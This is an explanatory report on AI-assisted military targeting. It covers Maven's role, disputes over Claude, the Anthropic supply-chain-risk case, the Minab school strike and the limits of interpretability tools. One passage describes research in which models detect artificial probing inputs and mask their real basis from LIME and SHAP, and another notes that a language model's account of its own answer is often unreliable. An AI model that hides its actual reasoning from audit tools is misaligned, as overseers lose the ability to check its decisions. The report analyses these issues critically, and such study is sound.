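If the weapon is an uncrewed ground launcher, there may be no pilot, and the approval could be the last human act before it fires. Nobody later in the process could then stop a strike that was approved by mistake. Under the usual definitions, the software would still be a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, because a person chose that particular target.

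Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in Britain, told Janes that a human stays in the loop but that the system can adapt, within the law, "to the extent that it [the military] wants to automate targeting". By this account, Palantir supplies the connection and each armed force decides how much to use it. Rozouvan adds that some European militaries are further along than others. All this is a seller's description of what its product can do, so it is weak evidence of how US forces fired on Iran.

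### What language models add

Recognition software works on pictures and a large language model works mostly on text, but the two can work together because the recognition software turns each detection into a short text record, such as "fuel truck, 02:10, this location, score 0.84". After a month there may be thousands of these records, too many for an analyst to compare.

The analyst can then ask in ordinary English which sites had more fuel trucks than usual at night this week. The model searches the records, directly or with the help of other programs, and returns one warehouse that had eleven instead of its usual two. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections and find patterns over time. He also said they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and work out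 possible courses of action.

Other uses are closer to office work. Company papers that CSIS reviewed describe tools that let users ask questions about uploaded documents, set up assistants with access to an organisation's information, and build new functions without writing code. Another tool helps staff apply the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies. Officials often used Maven's language models to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors, according to a source in *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline.

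According to defence officials cited by UA.News, Maven processes about six million pages of text a day. No staff could do this work without software, because reading that many pages at two minutes each would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days. Much of the processing may just be making documents searchable, so a language model does not necessarily summarise all of them.

The one-page brief may affect a strike through what it leaves out. Suppose the only evidence that the warehouse belongs to a missile unit is an eight-year-old report. If the brief omits the date, the commander has no reason to ask for newer evidence. A human assistant could also omit it, but an officer can ask the assistant why, whereas a language model's explanation of its own answer is often unreliable.

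### Did Claude rank targets?

From late 2024, Maven's main language model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Reporters disagree about what it did in the war with Iran. Klare writes that commanders could use Maven and Claude together to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the combined system could review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

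The BBC's sources are closer to Klare's view. They said that data from Maven went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets. By contrast, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Palantir's chief technology officer as calling targeting a process and denying that AI picks the targets.

Klare names no source for the ranking, and the newspaper names none for its statement that Claude does not create targets. Part of the disagreement is probably about the word "target". In US procedure, a place becomes a target for attack only after staff have nominated and validated it. If an analyst asks for a list of every known missile battery near the coast, ranked by importance, a reporter could fairly call the result a ranked target list, while an official could fairly call it a list of points of interest.

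Language models can easily produce such a list, so Klare's account of what the system could do is credible. The account doesn't show how often staff in the Iran war asked for one, or whether they followed its order. If the Pentagon kept records of users' questions, they could settle this. Anthropic may not be able to settle it. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that the company's chief executive said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the Minab school strike.

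### Targets processed, nominated and struck

Officials and company executives talk much more about Maven's speed than about its errors. Their figures are hard to compare because they count different things. A target the system has processed may be only a detection that somebody dismissed before anyone nominated it for a strike.

| Claim | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people match a cell with more than 2,000 staff | Staff needed for similar performance in exercises | CSIS |
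| 1,000 a day, or 5,000 with language models | Targets the system could process | GZERO Media |
| 1,000 an hour | Targeting decisions, including dismissals | Airwars |
| 1,000 by one person in four hours | Strikes planned | Stan |
| More than 1,000 in the first 24 hours in Iran | Targets struck | CSIS |
| More than 13,000 in 38 days in Iran | Targets struck | Klare |

None of these figures counts nominations, which would show how many of the software's suggestions people took seriously enough to propose.

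The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 comes from an assessment of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. The larger number refers to the unit that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war, because nobody is really jamming the radios or hiding among civilians. The two figures may also cover different kinds of staff. The 20 people were in the targeting cell itself, while the Iraq cell, according to the assessment, "benefitted from" more than 2,000, which could include supporting staff elsewhere. The 20 also relied on people outside the room, such as those who labelled the training pictures and maintained the software. Maven very likely saved a lot of labour, but the hundred-to-one ratio is doubtful.

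The claim that capacity rose from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day comes from Manson. The unnamed official described the same fivefold gain to her, so the two statements may be the same claim. At 5,000 targets a day, a team with ten people on duty around the clock could give each target just under three minutes of one person's time.

Palantir's Shyam Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours, or about 14 seconds per strike. If the planning consists of assigning aircraft and weapons to targets that others have already checked, software could plausibly do nearly all of it. But 14 seconds is far too short to find out what a building is used for, so the claim can't cover all of targeting.

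The number of targets struck is more reliable, because explosions leave evidence that outsiders can compare with the official count. CSIS says the first day's total in Iran was ten times what the US could have managed before Maven, but gives no source for the earlier limit. Maven probably wasn't the only reason for the high total, since staff can prepare attacks on fixed sites such as naval bases long before a war and use that work on the first day of a planned campaign.

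The later counts fit this explanation. Defence officials told reporters that US forces struck more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, so the next three days averaged about 330. The White House's total of 13,000 over the first 38 days averages about 340 a day. If Maven could really process 5,000 targets a day, it could handle about 15 for every one struck, and something other than the software must have limited the pace. The limits may have included aircraft, weapons and the supply of targets worth attacking. Stanley later said that the war had shown the need for a better view of the department's munitions stocks, which suggests that weapons were one of the limits.

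### The strikes of February 2024

The figures for Iran do not show which strikes depended on software, but the US military had briefly given such detail about strikes two years earlier. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan killed three people. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped to identify targets for the strikes. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. It was the first time the US had publicly acknowledged that machine learning helped with specific strikes.

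She described detection and perhaps some of the identification, but she didn't suggest that software approved anything. The command's list of targets included rocket launchers, which recognition software can be trained to find, and command centres, which usually look like any other building.

One of the strikes hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian in the February strikes and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths, identified him and asked whether AI had contributed to the error. A military spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point", then said the military had no way of knowing whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

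The two replies are hard to reconcile. An investigator who can't tell whether a strike was among those that used software can't be confident that it wasn't. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments, says they have not examined the targeting technology. So the earlier lack of any "indication" may only mean that nobody looked. Al-Rawi's death is well established, but it is unclear what part software played in it. The car could have been correctly identified, in which case he died because he was near it.

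### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic's Claude was the first advanced language model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The company's terms ruled out using it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop these limits and allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products.

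The Pentagon argues that armed forces must be able to use their software for every lawful purpose, without a supplier deciding which missions to support. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, also said that depending on one company's model was itself a mistake. Anthropic says that the government punished it for publicly defending two narrow safeguards. Seventeen former national security officials who support the company argue that the government came up with its reasons after making the decision. They point out that Hegseth issued the formal finding four days after announcing it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

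The government used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts have split. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in California found one designation invalid and an unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the risk depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would train it to refuse more.

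Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the government, which is little evidence for a forecast.

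Sankar said on 11 October that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Accounts differ on when it switched from Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said that the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and a Pentagon official told the BBC only on 5 October that it had stopped. Both accounts could be right if the late use was outside Maven, but several sources described Claude as embedded in the platform.

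Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He is a party to the dispute, and users' preferences don't show which model makes fewer mistakes. A new model may pick out different patterns in the same data, so officers can't assume their experience with the old one still applies.

The dispute has little direct effect on how much of a strike decision is automatic. Anthropic's limit on weapons applied to fully autonomous ones, and according to the official accounts, people approved the strikes on Iran. Another company's model can do the same searching and summarising.

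### Which of the nine steps Maven automates

Maven and its feeds largely automate data collection and detection. The recognition models also propose an identification, which a person is supposed to confirm, and software can update a vehicle's position as new data arrives. People still measure precise aimpoints and decide where to send many of the sensors.

Target nomination is partly automated. Software can assemble and sort a list of candidates, and staff decide which ones go forward. Reporters disagree about how far language models did the assembling and sorting in Iran. Weapon matching is more clearly automated, since the platform ranks the options and a person usually only has to choose one. Having sensor feeds and damage reports on the same screen speeds up assessment after a strike, but a person still has to recognise when the target was misidentified, such as when a supposed launcher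 was a timber lorry.

In the public accounts, a person approves every strike. Palantir says an armed force can connect the platform directly to a weapon, in which case release can be automatic after that approval. Vetting is the least visible step because the published demonstrations leave it out, although Maven can give the people who do it more information.

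## What went wrong in the strike on the school in Minab?

Palantir's demonstrations of Maven leave out vetting, the step that failed most clearly on the first day of the war with Iran. That morning, 28 February 2026, American missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces were attacking a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The school was next to the base and had once been part of it.

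The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its report. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from anonymous officials quoted in two news reports, one by CNN in July and one by Bloomberg in September. CNN had three sources on the decision to strike, and Bloomberg had more than two dozen current and former officials. Some officials may have talked to both CNN and Bloomberg. Many other outlets repeated the two reports without finding new sources.

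### The missiles and the dead

The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school's compound, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

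The physical evidence points to the United States. Just Security lists a video, geolocated by the investigative group Bellingcat, of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base on the day of the strike, and missile fragments that munitions experts found consistent with a Tomahawk. No other country in the war is known to operate the missile. By 11 March, military investigators had preliminarily concluded that the US was responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). President Trump had blamed Iran on 7 March without offering evidence, ProPublica reported. Israel said that it had neither carried out nor vetted the strike, Newser reports.

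Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that Iranian authorities gave The New York Times a total of at least 175, while Reuters (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students were killed.

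State media count 48 more children than Amnesty but 22 fewer adults, so late discoveries alone can't explain the difference. The two either classified some of the dead differently or worked from different lists. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the group spent months collecting the names and ages of the dead from public sources. Such a list is more useful than another total because others can check each name.

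### A school on a military record

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base as part of one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In December 2025, dozens of people appeared to be playing in the yard, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek version of CNN's July report. The school also had a website.

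The main US targeting database still classified the site as an IRGC facility. A former senior defence official explains in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialists designate a building as a possible target years in advance, with layers of oversight. After that, the record may go unreviewed until a commander considers a strike. This saves a lot of work on sites that are never attacked, but it also means a record may be at its most outdated when someone uses it.

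In 2019, one analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool wasn't connected to the database staff use to develop targets, and the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Nobody has published the note, so it isn't clear whether the analyst recognised a school or only noticed a new wall and some building work.

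The reports also disagree about the old classification. Officials told Bloomberg that the site was listed as an IRGC facility. According to Newser's summary, people familiar with the operation said that it was listed as a factory, possibly because it had been confused with a nearby arms depot. Both could be right, because a record can give an owner and a function. But if the record did say "factory", its age was not the only fault, because someone had apparently also mixed up two buildings.

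The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, which already showed the pitch and the painted walls. The staff's imagery may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show a playground. Or perhaps it showed the building clearly enough but nobody recognised it as a school, in which case newer imagery alone might not have helped.

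### The warnings

The Pentagon was running two targeting databases at the time. The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) dates from the 1980s, and analysts enter much of its data by hand. The Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which uses AI, is supposed to replace it, but the move is years behind schedule. MARS only became operational in 2026, and the authoritative targeting data still came from MIDB.

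Two of CNN's sources said that both databases clearly marked the information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use. The system for developing targets displayed a warning that the intelligence was years old and had to be rechecked, and staff needed a senior officer's approval to put such a site on the strike list. Senior commanders gave that approval for some sites, including the one in Minab. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

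Analysts had tried to update the records before the war but ran out of time, and information on many of the targets was more than ten years old. They started with what they called upper-tier targets, mostly those that were mobile or especially dangerous to US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. They gave fixed sites lower priority because buildings don't move.

This order makes sense for finding targets, because a launcher's position can be out of date within an hour. A building's position stays correct for decades, but its use can change, as when a barracks becomes a clinic. The analysts also ranked sites by the danger they posed to American forces, so a harmless building with an old military label would come near the end of the queue.

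The upper tier was also supposed to contain the targets that US forces were most likely to hit first. But the missiles hit the school about an hour into the war, and officials told Bloomberg that IRGC naval sites were high on the list for the opening attack. The site seems to have been a low priority for checking even though it was a high priority for striking. Different offices may have set the two rankings, or planners may have added the base to the first wave after analysts had ranked the sites for checking.

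The decision to go to war caused the hurry. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days after negotiations with Iran collapsed, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as acting quickly in combat, especially when the attacker chooses when to begin. Under the Pentagon's manual, the base was a deliberate target, the kind that planners are supposed to have time for.

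Investigators also found that staff had high confidence in the military classification at every stage. This is consistent with CNN's account of the warnings about the record's age, because an old record can still be correct. An officer could read that the information was ten years old and still be confident in it, since naval bases usually stay in the same place.

### The cuts to civilian protection

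The Pentagon once assigned about 200 people to reducing civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut their number by around 90 per cent before the war and removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets. At US Central Command, a team of ten shrank to one. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, confirmed this to a Senate committee but said the other nine were still working to reduce civilian casualties, according to AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths cut from 10 employees*. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the command refilled a handful of the positions during the operations in Iran.

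No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The rules did not require such a review, so even the full team of ten might not have looked at the site. If the team had worked twelve hours a day for four days on a list of 1,000 targets, it would have had about 29 minutes for each, enough to identify a school with a football pitch and a website. One person would have had less than three minutes for each. The team would have had more time for each site if it had reviewed only fixed sites near houses.

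### What Maven had to do with it

People had labelled the site as military years earlier, and the reporting contains no sign that recognition software mistook the school for a military building. The label went into Maven with the rest of the target data. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the site was then among the targets recommended for the first day, but did not explain whether the software recommended it or staff did so using the software. The Decoder states that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but what Claude did remains in dispute.

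Bloomberg's main finding about AI was that, according to the officials, some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why the staff expected this. One possible explanation is that the databases themselves marked old records, and staff assumed that Maven, which was built to merge such sources, would carry the marks over. If Maven dropped them, anyone who worked only in Maven would have seen no sign that a record was old. This is a guess, and nobody has published what Maven's screen showed for Minab.

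Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with the contracts partly supported the company. They said that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of such tools often understand them differently from what the contract says. Palantir may be right about the contract, but that doesn't establish what happened in the targeting cell. Nobody checks the data if the Pentagon is supposed to do it but its staff believe that the program does.

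*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed humans rather than AI. Just Security also reports that officials thought an AI-assisted mapping system was an unlikely cause. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

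These accounts disagree with Bloomberg's less than it appears from the headlines. Relying too much on a program is a human mistake, and a program that maps a wrong record and passes it on has worked as programmed. It is still unclear whether Maven's design made the mistake more likely, for instance by displaying a ten-year-old record the same way as one from last week. Albergotti's sources spoke in March, before the accounts of the bypassed warnings and of the staff's expectations came out.

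Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly added a function that searches the underlying intelligence again for anything that would disqualify a target. Central Command has tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The function was probably feasible before the war, since Palantir could add it within months, but that doesn't show that anyone had ordered it. Its value depends on what it can search. The old record and the old picture agreed with each other, so it would have needed a recent image, a public map or the analyst's note from 2019 to catch the error.

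### Which change would have stopped it

Correcting the record in 2019 would very probably have saved the school. Staff would have had no reason to nominate it as a target, and might have put it on the no-strike list. Connecting the analyst's tool to the database would have been slightly less certain to work, because someone would still have had to read the note and act on it. People reviewed the building several times without changing its classification, so they could also have left a note unread in the right database.

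In the last days before the war, commanders could also have refused to approve any fixed site with a warning until somebody had checked it. This required no new software or staff. A check that used a current image would almost certainly have revealed a school, and a search for the place by name might have too. Postponing some strikes could have lost the US part of the surprise, which matters against ships that can leave port. But the commanders could have taken the one walled-off building off the list and still attacked the rest of the base that morning.

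The full civilian-harm team would have improved the odds, but its review was optional, so it might not have reached Minab. More time would have helped if the analysts had used it to get as far as the fixed sites.

The outcome without Maven is the least certain. The false label was older than the platform, and staff working by hand from the same database would have found the same entry for an IRGC facility. But they would probably have approved far fewer targets in the time they had. If the US could have hit only 100 sites on the first day instead of 1,000, the school would not have been hit that day unless it ranked in the top 100, and accounts of its rank conflict. Maven may therefore have contributed to the deaths by making the target list longer. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces now use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable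 targets as possible. A longer list also leaves less time to check each target if the number of checkers stays the same.

Some of the staff expected Maven to flag old data, but a flag would have repeated a warning that commanders were already bypassing. Many of the targets had records more than ten years old, so an age warning would not have made the school stand out. A specific message, such as "possible playground, 2018 image", would have been much harder to dismiss.

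On this evidence, Albergotti's sources are mostly right about where the error came from and who let it pass. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg add a plausible reason why people later in the process did not look for it. The unpublished investigation could settle points that anonymous sources can't. Investigators should know whether the age warning appeared in Maven and whether software or a person chose the site for the first day. Their interviews should also show who approved the bypass, and whether that officer considered Minab individually or cleared a batch of old records, in which case perhaps nobody with authority thought about this building.

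### The UN mission's finding

In September 2026, an independent fact-finding mission on Iran reported to the UN Human Rights Council on two American strikes of 28 February. One hit the school, and the other scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in the town of Lamerd, killing 22 people. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The 18-page report is not binding, but lawyers could use it in a later court case.

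"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need, and the mission did not have the Pentagon's investigation. Still, it found that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". CNN's account of the warnings is relevant because an officer who overrides a message that the information needs checking can't easily claim to have been unaware of the risk. Human Rights Watch had argued in March that even if nobody meant to hit a school, the US had clearly not taken all feasible precautions.

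### The missing assessment and the withheld report

The US military normally assesses the damage from an important strike in three phases. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts completed these two phases within a week, and that the results indicated the US had hit the school. In the third phase, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered this phase by early July, which Cohen's three sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike.

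A US official gave Cohen a different explanation. The Pentagon had appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate, and the official said that this inquiry replaced the third phase and could not run alongside it. Such a rule makes sense, because the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated data and would have been examining its own work. One of Cohen's sources insisted that the two could have run at the same time. The sources also suspected a political motive. In 2025 a third-phase assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job.

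The dispute has practical consequences. While Central Command was still bombing Iran, it shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, so commanders choosing new targets may not have known exactly how the mistake at Minab had happened. Other fixed sites on their lists presumably had equally old records.

The general submitted his findings in April. The official told Cohen that Central Command then needed to investigate further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers. In July, Trump told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what happened, though he accepted that old intelligence might have been the cause. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been effectively complete for months. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The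 Straits Times in October, said Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff that the report would not come out before the elections. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was ongoing. The elections took place on 3 November, and the report seems not to have been released by late November.

Members of Congress have asked for the report several times. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March to ask what part AI, including Maven, had played in identifying the school as a target, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the inquiry continued. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also tries to force its release. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in mid-October. The Pentagon could delay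 the handover under the House clause, because the 30 days begin only when it declares the report complete. The clause also doesn't require the report to be published.

### Which of the nine steps failed

| Step | What happened at Minab | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Worked: satellites had photographed the playground by 2018 | Satellites, and later one analyst |
| Detect | No search took place, because the site was already on file | Analysts, years earlier |
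| Identify | Failed: the old military label stayed | Analysts, using a database that many of them updated by hand |
| Locate and track | The coordinates were apparently accurate, but for a school | Central Command officers, using Defense Intelligence Agency data |
| Nominate and rank | Failed: the site reached the first-day list | Staff and Maven, in unknown shares |
| Vet | Failed: reviewers trusted the label | Intelligence staff, imagery specialists and lawyers, without a civilian-harm specialist |
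| Match a weapon | No known error, but a cruise missile has no crew to take a last look | Not public |
| Approve and release | Failed: commanders bypassed the warning | Senior commanders, then the crew that fired |
| Assess the result | Two phases found the error within a week, and nobody had ordered the third by July | Military analysts |

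## Why can operators not see why a target was flagged?

The officers who approved the strike on the Minab school had a military label for the building and a warning that the label was old. They did not have the analyst's note from 2019, which was stored in one of several systems that, according to The Decoder, did not exchange data. An operator may have even less information when software produces the flag itself. GZERO Media reports that the army targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" could see little about why the machine had flagged anything.

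Operators may be unable to see why a target was flagged because the model's calculation is too large to read, because the data no longer includes its date and origin, or because somebody is keeping the reason secret. A language model can also give a reason that had little to do with its answer. People call all of these the "black box" problem, but a tool that fixes one may not help with the others.

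### A tree, a forest and a neural network

A short decision tree can print the reasons for its result, so an officer can challenge them even if the tree is a bad one. Suppose a program flags a parked vehicle as a missile launcher if it is longer than 11 metres, has more than four axles, and is within two kilometres of a known missile base. An officer who reads that the vehicle met all three conditions can realise that a mobile crane could meet them too, and look for the crane's boom.

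The NSA's SKYNET experiment used a random forest, which bases each score on far too many answers for an officer to read. In a forest of 500 trees with about 12 questions on each path, one score depends on some 6,000 answers. If 410 trees vote "courier", the score is 0.82. Anyone with the program can print all the answers, but the printout doesn't give a short reason for the score. One tree may have voted yes because the phone used many towers, and another because it made few calls. A third may have voted no because the phone used many towers, since most of the heavy travellers in its sample were bus drivers. Often no single fact explains the score, because changing any one of them would move only a few votes.

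A neural network doesn't ask questions in words at all. A colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels enters it as about 1.2 million numbers. In a common design, the first layer multiplies the numbers in each small patch by weights learned in training, adds them up and sets negative totals to zero. The next layer does the same with those totals, and so on through dozens of layers until a last sum becomes the score. One unit of an invented network might calculate:

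0.8 × edge + 0.5 × shadow − 0.6 × brightness

With an edge of 0.9, a shadow of 0.4 and a brightness of 0.2, the result is 0.80. A person can interpret this calculation only because the three inputs have names. In a real network, most units take in unnamed totals from earlier units, and one unit may respond to several unrelated things, such as wheels and window frames. Engineers can inspect every number, but they usually can't turn the numbers into a short, true statement about a particular output that an officer could check against the picture.

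Targeting systems also chain such programs together. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military AI, describes several kinds of algorithm that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. If a language model in Maven picks out a warehouse because eleven fuel trucks visited it, the officer has a reason that sounds complete but still doesn't know why a neural network identified those eleven objects as fuel trucks.

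### What a heat map can and can't show

Engineers have built tools that try to recover a reason afterwards. Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known version, SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP adds the features in every possible order and averages the change each one makes to the score.

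Take a courier detector with only two features and these invented scores:

| What the program knows about the phone | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| It uses many towers | 0.30 |
| It only receives calls | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 |

The towers add 0.20 if they come first and 0.60 if they come second, so their share is the average, 0.40. The same calculation gives the incoming calls 0.30. The two shares and the starting score add up to the full score of 0.80. But an officer who reads "towers: 0.40" could easily think that heavy travel was enough to make the man a suspect, when neither habit alone would have reached the threshold of 0.5.

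For images, the usual tool is a heat map that colours the parts of the picture that most affected the score. One way to make one is to cover each patch in turn with a grey square and rerun the network. If the score for "launcher" falls from 0.84 to 0.80 when the square covers the axles, but to 0.35 when it covers the trees, the network is probably recognising a place where launchers hide.

For *“Why Should I Trust You?”* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which all the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw a sample of its results, ten trusted it. After the students saw which parts of the pictures it relied on, only three did. The same method might have helped Maven's developers find out what the software had learned from their desert pictures.

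Other heat maps reveal little about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer, Muelly and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so a map that explained them should have changed completely. Some methods' maps did change, but guided backpropagation, a popular method, kept producing much the same picture. It was largely tracing the outlines of objects, so an analyst who saw a launcher's outline light up would find the map convincing even though it revealed little about why the network had flagged the launcher.

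Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image affected the network's output, not how the network interpreted them. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) includes two maps of the same photograph of a husky. One shows the evidence that it is a husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute, and they look almost identical. Similarly, a map with the wheels coloured red would not help an officer tell a launcher from a timber lorry, since both have wheels.

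A developer can also deliberately fool attribution tools. LIME (the method from the husky experiment) and SHAP both probe a model with artificial inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes programs that judged real people by race but switched to a harmless feature whenever an input looked artificial, and the tools often reported the harmless feature. Nobody has accused a military supplier of doing this, but a buyer who relies on such a tool as proof should know it is possible.

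These methods are most useful to developers, who can compare thousands of maps and look for a pattern such as snow. They are much less useful to an officer who has one map and a few minutes.

### Two reports or one report twice

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when, and what was done to it. Data fusion tends to remove this record, because a map with one symbol per building is easier to use than one with nine documents per building. The symbol may show "military, high confidence" whether the documents are nine recent photographs or one old report and eight copies.

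The difference can be calculated. Suppose that the odds that a certain site is military are 1 to 10 before anyone reads a report on it, which is a probability of 9 per cent. A report arrives that is five times likelier if the site is military than if it is civilian. The rule is to multiply the odds by five. A second report of the same strength arrives, and if it is independent, the officer multiplies by five again:

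1/10 × 5 × 5 = 25/10, or a probability of 71 per cent

If both reports copy one source, the second adds nothing:

1/10 × 5 = 5/10, or a probability of 33 per cent

The screen shows two reports in both cases, although the site is probably military in one and probably civilian in the other. In one intermediate case, the second analyst looked at the pictures herself but had already read the first report. Her agreement might then multiply the odds by 1.5, giving odds of 7.5 to 10, or a probability of 43 per cent. No program can calculate this probability properly unless someone recorded who had read what.

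Intelligence agencies made this mistake long before they had such software. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. About a hundred reports were based on it.

Software adds new ways for a single source or error to look like independent confirmation. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises a warning that American agencies will probably use the same few language models on overlapping data, so five agencies might give a president the same assessment because of a shared flaw. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that decision-support systems work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to mix secret intelligence with commercial and public information, where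 an enemy can plant forgeries. A forged document repeated on five websites may look like five sources.

### Fifteen thousand reasons to suspect a house

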